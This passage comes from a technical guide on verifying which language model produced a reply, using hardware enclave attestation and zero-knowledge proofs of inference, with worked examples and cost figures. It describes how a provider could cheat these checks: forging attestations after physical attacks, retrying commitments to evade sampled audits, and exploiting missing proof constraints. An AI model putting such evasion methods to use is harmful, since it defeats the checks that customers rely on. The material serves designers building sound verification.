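The pieces of evidence must come from the same run, as well as agree on the arithmetic. Suppose the provider runs the 70-billion-parameter model in a genuine enclave. The firm receives the reply "1 March" with a valid signature over the prompt, the reply and a one-time number, but the signed report doesn't identify the weights. At the audit, the provider runs the integer version of the 405-billion-parameter model on the same lease, gets "1 June", and generates a valid proof that the committed model produced that answer. A contract that checks only that the signature and proof are valid will accept both, although the promised model never produced "1 March".

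Comparing the two replies would expose this cheat, but less reliably when replies are short. Suppose a customer asks only yes-or-no questions, and the two models agree on 95% of them. A provider could answer everything with the smaller model and run the larger one only for audits. With a 1% audit rate, the contract would catch the cheat on one reply in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

The provider should therefore commit to the trace before it learns which replies the contract will audit, and the proof should be required to match that commitment. In Song's scheme, the statement that the provider proves includes a commitment to the trace. A provider that skipped the larger model would have no valid trace to commit to, so it would fail every audit.

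All the layers should refer to one record of the run. *TAO* shows how compact this can be. Its provider posts a single hash,

*C*₀ = *H*(*r_w* ‖ *r_g* ‖ *H*(*x*) ‖ *H*(*y*) ‖ *meta*),

where *r_w* commits to the weights, *r_g* commits to the sequence of operations, *x* is the request and *y* is the reply. The last part, *meta*, includes the type of GPU, the kernel versions, the number formats and the length of the challenge window. The formula has no one-time number, so a provider could send two customers who ask the same question one stored reply with the same hash. Song's statement includes one-time numbers from both the client and the server, along with the acceptance thresholds.

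A combined scheme could use a record with these fields:

- the weight commitment
- the full request, including a commitment to any hidden prompt
- the full reply
- the client's one-time number
- the sampling rule and seed
- the numeric rule, meaning the number format and any tolerance
- the commitment to the trace, if the scheme has one

The enclave signs the hash of this record, the proof takes the same fields as its public inputs, and the contract stores the hash for challengers. The firm's software fills in the request, the reply and the one-time number from its own copy, hashes the record, and rejects evidence with a different hash. The encoding should state the length of each field. Otherwise, two different records can share a hash because "12" followed by "3" produces the same string as "1" followed by "23".

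The weight commitment needs extra care because the layers may compute it differently. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, publishes a commitment to the weights and ties it to the attested server, so clients can check it with each request. But an enclave might hash a file of floating-point weights, while a proof system commits to integers in a different format. The two values will then differ even if the provider is honest, so the firm can't compare them to find out whether both layers used the same weights.

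If the weights are public, anyone can convert the file once and check both commitments. For secret weights, a reviewed program in an enclave could read the file, compute both commitments and sign them together. The link would then depend on the hardware, so someone who broke that enclave could attach a proof of one model to the name of another. A proof of the conversion would avoid this weakness. Serving the integer version also simplifies the link, because the enclave and the prover can start from the same file.

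The numeric rule also has to define what counts as a wrong reply. If challengers allow for rounding but the audit requires strict equality, an honest reply could survive every challenge and then fail the audit, and the provider would lose its bond. A designer can find such conflicts before launch by running several thousand test requests through the enclave's program, the prover and the challenger's software, and comparing the results. Consistency also needs checking within a single layer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, formal protocol and running code all match, so someone has to check the formal statements by hand.

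## Setting up the hardware layer

Anyone can generate a key and use it to sign the record of a run. The signature on a reply is therefore useful only if an attestation shows that the key belongs to a reviewed program inside a genuine enclave, and that this program signs only what it has computed. Audits and challenges start from the signed record, so a designer has to get the attestation right before adding either.

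### What the attestation must cover

For a large language model, the attestation must cover the processor, the GPU, the code, the weights and the key that signs replies. For each part, the table shows how a provider could cheat if it were left out of the attestation, and whether two of the combined designs cover it.

| Item | What a provider could do without it | Chan and colleagues | Virani |
|---|---|---|---|
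| Processor | Imitate an enclave in ordinary software | Covered | Covered |
| GPU | Read the lease or alter results on an unprotected GPU | Assumes a suitable GPU, but the signed report has no GPU evidence | Names only processor enclaves |
| Code | Run a program that signs anything | Covered | Covered |
| Weights | Load the 70-billion-parameter model | Not covered unless the program checks them | A hash, registered in advance |
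| Signing key | Sign replies outside the enclave | The chip's own key signs a report for each reply | The chip's own key signs a report for each reply |

A GPU that supports confidential computing has its own identity key and certificates. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a start-up program in the processor's enclave that fetches the GPU's attestation and adds the result to the processor's report. The processor and GPU also encrypt the traffic between them. Without these steps, a genuine enclave could send the lease to an unprotected GPU. The 405-billion-parameter model needs several GPUs, and the attestation has to cover each one. The links between the GPUs also need protection, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) leaves outside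 its scope.

The measurement also has to include the settings. A start-up option that cuts every prompt to 8,000 tokens would remove the end of a long lease without changing the program's hash. Gloria Z considers such omissions from the measurement perhaps the most likely way for an attestation to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design.

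### Measuring the program and measuring the weights

Chan and colleagues treat a match with their registry of approved programs as proof of which model ran, but a match identifies only the program. In their example, a provider that runs an 8-billion-parameter model is caught because the attestation lists the "8B binary". However, the same program can load different models. The enclave loads the weights after it starts, and the processor measures only what is present at launch, so the attestation doesn't cover the weights. The registry can identify the model only if every approved program contains the weights or checks them against a built-in hash, which the protocol doesn't require.

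Virani adds a hash of the weights to the signed report. The hash comes from a registry because hashing a 14-gigabyte model takes about 15 seconds, too slow to repeat for every request. However, a registered hash only identifies the weights that should be loaded. If the enclave copies it into the report without hashing the file it has loaded, the provider can load any weights.

Hashing the weights once at start-up solves this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this and reuses the result for every later request. It also issues separate attestations for the weights, for the inputs, and for the output together with the model and system prompt, each with a one-time number from the verifier. At Virani's speed, hashing the 405-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form (810 gigabytes) would take about 14 minutes, which is acceptable if the server then runs for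 weeks.

The machine's operator could still change the file after the check but before the program reads it. Tinfoil closes this gap by checking every read. Its tool, Modelwrap, splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes them, and combines the hashes in a tree with a single root hash. The root hash goes into the start-up settings, which the processor measures. When the program reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error if they don't match. The attestation therefore commits the enclave to its weights before it loads any of them.

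Anyone can recompute the root hash of a public model. If the weights are private, the law firm can confirm that the model was the same on Monday and Friday, but not that it was the one advertised.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to link two versions of a model, such as the floating-point and integer ones. An enclave loads the original weights, compresses them, and publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions.

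### From the chip maker's key to the signed reply

The chip maker's certificate for a processor's key leads back to a root key that the maker holds. The program in the enclave generates a key pair and has the processor include the public key in its signed report. The program keeps the private key in protected memory and uses it to sign the record of each run. The firm can then check the processor's report once per session instead of once per reply.

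Some services attest only to the key for the encrypted connection. That is enough to convince the firm while it is connected, but it gives the firm no proof to show an arbitrator, because both ends of the connection share the session's secret keys and the firm could have invented the reply itself. A scheme with audits and bonds therefore needs a separate signing key.

Tinfoil publishes software that makes the client's main checks in order: it asks for the report, verifies the signatures, fetches the expected measurement, compares the two, and then accepts only connections that use the attested key. For a layered scheme, the firm's software should carry out these steps:

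1. Send a one-time number and ask for a report that contains it.
2. Follow the signatures on the report back to the processor maker's root certificate, and reject revoked chips and firmware with known flaws.
3. Do the same for every GPU.
4. Confirm that debugging is off and that the measurement matches a program that someone trustworthy has reviewed.
5. Compare the hash of the weights with the commitment for the promised model.
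6. Take the encryption and signing keys from the report, then encrypt the lease and send it.
7. When the reply arrives, rebuild the record from the firm's own copy of the request and reply, and check the signature on it.

The lease must not leave the firm's computer before step 6, because if a check fails after the lease is sent, the firm can't make it secret again. Step 4 also requires a link between the measurement and the source code that the reviewer read. The best link is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical program. Tinfoil builds its releases on GitHub's servers and records them in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The log makes it harder to give one customer an altered program.

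### Gateways

Many customers reach a model through a gateway, such as an app or a reseller, that passes messages to the enclave. If the gateway checks the attestation and only reports to the customer that the check passed, the customer is trusting the gateway instead of the hardware.

A gateway can also break the chain when the customer's software does check the attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in the end-to-end encryption at Venice, a reseller. The prompt is encrypted on its way to the enclave, and the enclave encrypts its answer with a key sent with the request. But that key is outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the field that contains it every time. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers. An attestation can't reveal this,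 because the enclave is running the program it is supposed to run. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

The client should put the return key inside the encrypted request, and the enclave should include it in the signed record. A gateway could also add an instruction to the prompt or send it to a different model. The firm would detect either change at step 7, because its own record would not match the signed one. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces open-source software from Google Cloud that encrypts prompts and replies all the way between the client and the enclave, so designers don't have to invent their own message format.

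### What an enclave costs

Chan and colleagues assume that an enclave makes a model 15% to 20% slower. They took this range from Nvidia's theoretical figures for its H100 GPU and simulated the hardware in their own experiments. They also say that their design reaches 99% of the throughput of a centralised system, which can't be right if the enclave alone slows the model by 15%.

Measurements from 2025 show smaller losses than Chan and colleagues assumed. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3%. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. A service with 100 GPUs would therefore need about 3 to 9 more to handle the same traffic, instead of the 18 to 25 that Chan and colleagues' assumption implies. A model that runs across several GPUs may lose more because the GPUs have to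 encrypt the data they exchange, so a provider should test its own configuration.

Checking the weights slows start-up. In Tinfoil's 2026 tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification, and the hashes added 0.8% to the file size. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the check has no effect on speed. The delay matters mainly to a provider that starts extra servers to meet sudden demand.

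### Anthropic's and Google's designs

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system meant to protect model weights from theft and keep users' data private. Most of the software that serves the model handles only encrypted data. A small program called the loader decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip, and encrypts the result. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the program. A security chip measures each stage of the loader machine's startup, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the final measurement is correct.

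Some AI chips could not share encrypted memory with a processor, so Anthropic relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among its users. Anthropic presented the design in June 2025 as early research, not as a product.

The design would need additions before it could serve as the first layer of a scheme for verifying replies. The measurement identifies the loader, but the loader will run any approved program, so the measurement doesn't show which model answered. The loader would need to hash the weights it decrypts and sign the replies. Customers would also need their own access to the attestation, since the keyserver decides which machines to trust. Anthropic was considering keyservers run by other parties, which would reduce this dependence.

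Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) is at least a partial counterexample to the common objection that enclaves don't extend to AI chips other than GPUs. It describes a system that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The ordinary servers use AMD's enclaves, and the TPUs sit in what Google calls a hardened platform, with security "comparable to a typical TEE". Only attested software can run on this platform, and administrators can't log in to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another option for chips with no enclave of their own, which is to attach them to the processor's enclave as an extension.

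So the objection no longer holds as a matter of engineering, but outsiders can't verify Google's protection the way they can verify an Nvidia GPU's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review by the security firm NCC Group, which Google hired for 100 person-days of work. The reviewers found that the user's phone encrypts data with a public key that comes with its software, without checking the hardware's signature. A Google key store holds the matching private key and decrypts data only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, Google's central scheduler. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The chain of trust therefore ends with Google instead of an independent chip maker.

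Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data, for example by issuing false tokens. Their review did not cover the AMD enclaves. Google publishes hashes of its server programs and said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until they can, the system helps Google catch an intruder but doesn't help a customer who suspects Google of substituting a model.

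Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* shows that a company can add safeguards on hardware it doesn't own. Apple now runs some of its AI features on Google Cloud with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and it requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. It publishes all the programs for outside inspection. It also requires the host's software to be attested and inspected, because it doesn't rely on enclaves alone to stop attacks by a privileged operator.

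### Enclave services that failed with the hardware intact

Miller's article also covers two break-ins at providers that sell private inference in enclaves. The researcher HD Moore discovered the first by planting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watching for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The attackers had broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. The server they reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave wasn't protecting it.

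Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's enclave by exploiting SGLang, the open-source program that served the models. An administrative function had no password, and a bug in NEAR AI's own software let an outside request reach it.

NEAR AI's case is worse for a layered scheme, because a customer who checked the attestation would have found nothing wrong. The enclave had loaded the published program, which contained the flaw. Someone who can run code inside an enclave may be able to sign false replies with its genuine key. The firm's software therefore needs a way to reject a measurement as soon as someone finds a flaw in the program, and the scheme should prioritize auditing replies from the days before the discovery. Public logs of past attestations help because they show which program was running on a given day.

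Miller found little outside scrutiny of this software. The only professional audit, by zkSecurity in 2025, covered dstack, a component that both providers use. None of the private inference providers Miller knew of had a bug bounty that covered their enclave service. Volunteers did much of the reviewing instead. One company, teemoon, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and reported the missing password as early as August, but did not find the other steps of the attack.

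These incidents show that buying the right chips is only a small part of the work. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws among the risks that its reference design doesn't cover. The design doesn't cover outages either, since an operator can always refuse to run the enclave. The incidents don't show that enclaves make a service less secure. Private inference providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so the sample is tiny, and Miller thinks that proper use of an enclave would have stopped the Phala breach.

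### Attacks on the hardware

Some published attacks require only control of the host machine's software, which every provider has. In 2018, Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel's older enclaves. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, let a malicious host interfere with programs inside AMD's enclaves, breaking the guarantee that nobody can alter them while they run. Intel and AMD both responded with patches. *SNPeek*, a research tool, records which parts of memory a program in an AMD enclave uses. The contents stay encrypted, but the pattern can reveal something about them, so this kind of leak threatens the confidentiality of the lease and not the correctness of the reply.

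Other attacks need physical access. In October 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, which defeated protections in both Intel's and AMD's enclaves with a device that cost about $50. Later that month, another team published TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and forge reports with them. The team also showed that an attacker could use this method to undermine the protection of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks.

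The risk from a software attack ends when the provider installs the patch, which the firm can require by rejecting reports from old firmware. A patch doesn't end the risk from a physical attack, so the firm should assume that a determined provider with its own data centre can forge any attestation, and should rely on proofs or challengers to catch it. The hardware layer is stronger if the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the provider's staff can't touch them and a physical attack would need help from inside the cloud company.

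But an attacker doesn't need to enter the provider's data centre, because a key from any genuine chip of the right type, including one the attacker bought, can sign a report that passes a basic check. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept only certificates from processors in a data centre they trust. Apple records all the Google Cloud hardware in its system in a verifiable ledger, where entries can be added but not changed. Such lists exclude chips in an attacker's laboratory, but not a listed machine that someone on site has tampered with.

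### Whether an attestation is a proof

Russinovich and colleagues argue that attestations can serve as zero-knowledge proofs. In their basic design, a program in an enclave reads a public statement and some private data, checks that the data supports the statement, and requests an attestation only if it does. If the hardware is secure, nobody can obtain that attestation without data that supports the statement, so the method has the soundness of a proof. The attestation is a signature on values fixed before the private data arrived, so it reveals nothing about the data.

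An enclave can also combine secrets from people who don't trust one another. The provider can supply its weights and the firm its lease without either seeing the other's data, which a zero-knowledge proof alone doesn't allow. But proof systems are easier to update, because a new version is only a software change, while changing the cryptography behind attestations takes coordination among many companies and possibly new chips. Russinovich and colleagues accept that "evidence" may be a more accurate word than "proof" for both methods.

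Gloria Z is more sceptical, mainly because of the root keys. Whoever controls a chip maker's root key can certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign any report in its name. An audit of the provider's software would not reveal this, and a government might be able to force a chip maker in its own country to cooperate. Gloria Z counts this among the problems with no settled solution. With open chip designs, outsiders could more easily check how the hardware works, but they would still have to trust whoever issues the certificates.

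An attestation also describes the machine only at launch, so the report won't change if an attacker later takes over the operating system inside the enclave. It covers only one enclave, so the operator can start a second one beside it with a different model. The second enclave doesn't matter to the law firm, whose reply comes from the enclave it checked, but it matters to a regulator or treaty inspector looking for undeclared work. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit on training in one proposed treaty.

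Even so, Gloria Z thinks most of the flaws can be fixed, and that companies selling private AI services have a commercial reason to fix them. This is compatible with Russinovich and colleagues' argument, which holds only if the hardware is trustworthy. The firm can reasonably assume that it is if its provider only wants to save money and rents its servers from an established cloud company. But the assumption is a poor one for a treaty between rival states, because the inspected party has physical access to the chips and may have influence over the company that made them.

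## Setting up the proof layer

A proof of inference is valid no matter who owns the chips, so it works where attestation is weakest. The provider can generate the proof on other machines after sending the reply.

### From a finished reply to equations

The provider first commits to the weights. Pogorelec reports that this takes about 39 minutes per model for FlashProve, and that each customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The likely reason is a problem Song describes in many schemes, where each proof reveals a few positions of the encoded weights and someone who collected enough of them could decode the rest.

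At FlashProve's speed, one GPU proving 1,024-token requests would take almost five years to reach that limit, but 1,000 GPUs would take under two days. Customers of a large provider would then need regular assurance that each new commitment is to the same weights as the last. Song's design has no such limit, because the positions that would be revealed stay hidden inside the proof. However, the encoded weights take up to 64 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes for the 405-billion-parameter model.

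The next steps come after the reply. Lagrange, the company behind the DeepProve proof system, says the software runs the model, records the trace, proves each operation in it, and then combines the results into one proof.

A prover can save work by waiting for the finished text. A model needs one pass per token to write a reply, but a prover that already has the whole text can run it through the model in a single pass and show that each token was the right choice at its position. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence instead of proving the generation process. The single pass probably explains why checking every token made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed.

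The prover then turns each layer of the model into equations over a finite field. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Every value is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and the result of each addition or multiplication is the remainder after division by *p*. If *p* is 101, for example, 60 + 50 = 9. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a cheating prover's incorrect polynomial is very unlikely to match the correct one at a point chosen randomly from a very large field.

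### Checking a matrix product with sum-check

The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value at a random point. We can illustrate it with the matrices from the Freivalds example, where *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the correct product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The real protocol takes remainders modulo *p*, but these numbers are small enough to leave that out.

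1. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write *C* as a formula: *C*(*i*, *j*) = 19(1 − *i*)(1 − *j*) + 22(1 − *i*)*j* + 43*i*(1 − *j*) + 50*ij*. This gives the four entries when *i* and *j* are 0 or 1, but it also has values everywhere else. *A* and *B* have similar formulas.
2. The checker picks random values, say *i* = 2 and *j* = 3, and finds that *C*(2, 3) = 100.
3. If the product is right, 100 must equal *A*(2, 0)*B*(0, 3) + *A*(2, 1)*B*(1, 3). The checker doesn't have *A* or *B*, so the prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = *A*(2, *k*)*B*(*k*, 3), which works out as 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*².
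4. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random *k*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
5. The prover uses its commitments to show that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16. Their product is 144, so the checker accepts.

If the prover claims 51 instead of 50, *C*(2, 3) becomes 106, and the prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. It could send 43 + 18*k* + 2*k*², but at *k* = 4 this gives 147, while the committed values still give 144, so the checker rejects it. A false polynomial of degree two can match the true one at no more than two values of *k*, so it passes this step with probability at most 2/*p*. Song draws the random values from a field with about 2¹⁹² elements.

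In most of the 405-billion-parameter model's matrix products, each entry is a sum of 16,384 terms. Numbering those terms takes 14 binary digits, so steps 3 and 4 run 14 times, once per digit. The checker handles a few dozen numbers, even when the weight matrix has 268 million entries. Unlike Freivalds' test, sum-check works with secret weights because the checker never needs the weights themselves.

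In a model, *B* holds weights and *A* holds values from the previous layer. The prover settles the claim about *B* using the weight commitment. This is a polynomial commitment, so the prover can show what the committed polynomial equals at a given point but can't change the polynomial afterwards. The claim about *A* becomes the starting point for the previous layer's check, and so on back to the prompt, which the firm has. To hide the weights, the prover also masks what it sends with random values.

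With the Fiat–Shamir method, the firm doesn't have to be online to pick the random numbers. The provider computes each one as a hash of everything it has sent so far, and the firm's software later recomputes the hashes.

### Lookups for everything else

The exponentials in softmax and tests of whether a number is positive are hard to express as additions and multiplications. The prover instead supplies the results of these operations and shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

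One common method counts how often the prover uses each row. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover uses 3, 5 and 3. It commits to the counts 2, 0 and 1. The checker then draws a random number λ and tests whether

1/(λ − 3) + 1/(λ − 5) + 1/(λ − 3) = 2/(λ − 3) + 0/(λ − 4) + 1/(λ − 5).

The two sides match. If the prover had used 6, the left side would include 1/(λ − 6), and whatever counts the prover chose, the two sides would differ for almost every λ. The same test works for input-output pairs once a random combination turns each pair into one number.

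### Checking the proof

The firm needs only an ordinary processor to check proofs. FlashProve's fast verifier takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and about 21 seconds with one, so the extra threads barely help. An evaluator with 1,000 proofs should therefore check 24 at a time, one per thread. If memory allows this without slowing each check, the whole set would take about 15 minutes, compared with nearly five hours if checked one at a time with all 24 threads.

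### How the cost fell

In 2024, ZKML took 3,652 seconds to prove a run of a GPT-2 language model with 81 million parameters on a server with 128 virtual processors. The same year, zkLLM took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a speed-up of about 185 times over ZKML. Proving a run was still far slower than running the model. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine, it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that GPT-2 had processed in 94.55 milliseconds, or about 1,560 times as long.

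More processors didn't help much, because memory access limited the prover's speed beyond 16 threads. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised its memory use from 240 to 532 gigabytes. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore split the proof into parts that separate processors can generate at the same time. Neighbouring parts commit to the same boundary values, which provides the link between slices that DSperse lacks. Splitting the proof made proving up to 6.84 times as fast, and generating the parts one after another cut memory use by a factor of up to 8.1.

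The largest improvement came in 2026 with FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its expert sub-networks. The prover handles only the roughly 17 billion parameters that each token uses and loads the weights one layer at a time, so it needs just one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

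| System | Model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 on one A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.4 on a 192-core server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.02 |
| Attestable | A different model | 53 to 77 on one H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 on one H100 GPU |

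Infobae cites Anthropic's report as giving a figure of 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with VerInf. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast on the same model. Gailly and colleagues reached 31 tokens a second by spreading DeepProve across several machines, and DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Attestable has not published its code, and noze reports that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results. FlashProve's speed is easier to confirm because anyone with the right GPU can run it.

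A fairer comparison between models accounts for how many parameters each token uses. By that measure, FlashProve does about 56 times as much work per second as zkLLM, partly because it runs on an H100, a newer chip than the A100 used for zkLLM.

### What the speed means for one reply

At 110 tokens a second, a 1,024-token request takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time. That rate appears to be for a full batch of requests, while the 58.8 seconds that Merbaum and colleagues cite is probably the wait for one proof on its own. A customer who needs one reply proved would therefore probably wait about 80 seconds, including the check, rather than the 26 seconds calculated from the batch rate.

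The 9.3 seconds matter more for cost. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a proof costs less than one cent. The law firm can easily afford that, but proving everything would greatly increase a provider's compute bill. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as reading the same text, depending on the load, so a provider with 1,000 GPUs reading prompts would need 72,000 to 94,000 more.

These ratios overstate the overhead of proving long replies. A server spends more GPU time writing a token than reading one, but the prover handles both in the same pass. If writing a token took ten times as long as reading one, proving it would take seven to nine times as much GPU time as writing it.

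Merbaum and colleagues' method for models with public weights uses no proofs. Their laptop stored 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of the model's 400 gigabytes. The server did no extra computation, but it has to send the result of every matrix product. For a 32-billion-parameter model, these results took up 13.8 megabytes per token, or 6.9 gigabytes for a 500-token reply, compared with 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

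### What FlashProve can't prove yet

FlashProve couldn't prove the law firm's request. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, about 750 words, so only the first two pages of the lease would fit. It also works only for mixture-of-experts models, and Llama 3.1 405B isn't one. Even if a later version supported dense models like this one, each token would use 24 times as many parameters as in Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time grew in proportion, a 1,024-token request would take almost four minutes of GPU time to prove.

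Longer contexts are hard because attention works on pairs of tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 16,384 multiplies most of the work by 16, but the number of pairs by 256. Attestable says its system handles 16,000 tokens, enough for many leases, and calls this limit temporary.

Besides serving the integer version, the provider has to make decoding deterministic, either by always picking the most likely token or by sampling with a fixed seed.

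The proofs hide the weights but not the model's architecture. The time a proof takes may also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of scope. For example, a proof could take longer when the prompt activates more of the experts. A provider could release every proof at a fixed deadline, as Song does, but it would still have to stop outsiders from learning when the GPUs finished.

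Anthropic wrote mathematical proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. These cover soundness and zero knowledge for a single request. Song notes that nobody has yet formalised zero knowledge for batches, although batches are probably how FlashProve reaches its top speed. The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the fast verifier, which is written in C++. A slower verifier written in Lean agreed with it on every test proof, and a firm could use both for important replies.

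The prover has no formal guarantee either, but this matters less to the firm. A mistake in the prover could leak the provider's weights or stop honest proofs from passing, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false proof. Ticong reports that FlashProve's documentation labels the code an unmaintained research artifact, so a company that adopts it would have to maintain it.

### Proving only some blocks of a reply

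A provider can reduce the work by committing to the whole run and then proving only a random selection of blocks, as in *Seal, Then Sample*. Song reports that this system, called SLP, proved 5 of Llama-2-70B's 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random, and the other two were the first and last blocks. If every block took equally long, proving all 163 would take more than 11 hours. SLP's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't fully protect secret weights.

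The chance of catching a cheat is easy to work out. Suppose a share *s* of the computation is wrong. A random sample misses the wrong part with probability 1 − *s*. If *k* samples are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

A substitute model makes practically every block wrong, so one sample is enough to detect it. Detecting smaller cheats with 99% probability takes 7 samples if half the computation is wrong, 44 if a tenth is, and 459 if a hundredth is.

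This formula assumes that the provider gets only one attempt. With Fiat–Shamir, the provider computes the random draw itself, so it can change a random value in its commitment, compute a new draw, and repeat until the sample misses all the wrong blocks. Song therefore allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the chance that at least one succeeds to be no more than 2⁻⁴⁰. When half the computation is wrong, each sample halves the chance of escape, so Song needs 64 + 40 = 104 samples and uses 105.

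FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. Separate pools are important for a long lease. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the generated text accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If there were a single pool, a provider could write the whole reply with a cheaper model and still get only that 5% wrong.

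The formal guarantee doesn't cover cheats below Song's default threshold of one half, but sampling can still catch them because every sampled block has to be right. The table shows how likely the samples are to catch a cheat in one attempt, and how many attempts a cheater would need on average to escape 105 samples.

| Share of the pool that is wrong | Caught by 3 samples | Caught by 105 samples | Average attempts to escape 105 samples |
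|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 65% | 3 |
| 10% | 27% | 99.998% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 49% | Almost always | 15 billion |
| 30% | 66% | Almost always | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50% | 88% | Almost always | 4 × 10³¹ |

The amount of wrong work that goes undetected therefore depends on how much computation each retry takes. If each attempt takes only a few hashes, 64,000 attempts are trivial and 15 billion are feasible, so a determined provider could get a tenth to a fifth of the work wrong in every reply without being caught, but would have little chance with anything close to half.

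Having someone else supply the random number after the provider has committed is more efficient than adding samples, because the provider can't retry privately. Song's version is designed for about a billion draws and a failure chance of 2⁻²⁰, so it needs only 51 samples per pool. The firm's own software could supply the number, but others would then have to trust that the firm didn't share it with the provider in advance.

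Song's proofs are still slow, even with sampling. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof with 153 samples took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as running the model. FlashProve's ratio of proving time to running time is no higher, even for a complete proof of a far larger model. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Song's prover also hides the architecture and handles ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Song's ratio should also improve for larger models, because the number of samples stays the same as models grow. Song has run the prover on a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six samples.

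*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme that reveals parts of the trace instead of proving them. Its tests included attempts to construct a false trace that looked genuine, for example by optimising made-up values until they fitted. All of these attempts failed, but a better attack might succeed, whereas a sound proof system rules out whole classes of attack in advance.

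### How proof systems fail

A missing equation can let a false statement pass. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A prover can express it as *y* = *bx*, where *b* is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Further equations have to force *b* to be 0 or 1 and to match the sign of *x*. If the designer forgets the equation that restricts *b* to 0 or 1, the prover may be able to set *b* to 7, or whatever value gives the output it wants. Honest runs would still pass every test, so people would notice the gap only if they tried to cheat.

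Finite fields create a similar risk. When *p* is 101, 144 and 43 are the same number, so a sum that grows too large can be mistaken for a much smaller one. Merbaum and colleagues prevent this by scaling the numbers so that no input can produce a sum above the limit.

A design can also prove a true statement that is useless for verification. An early version of FlashProve-Next used short algebraic summaries of the trace in place of ordinary hashes. Song discarded it because so many different traces fit each summary that a consistent one always exists, whether or not the provider ran the model.

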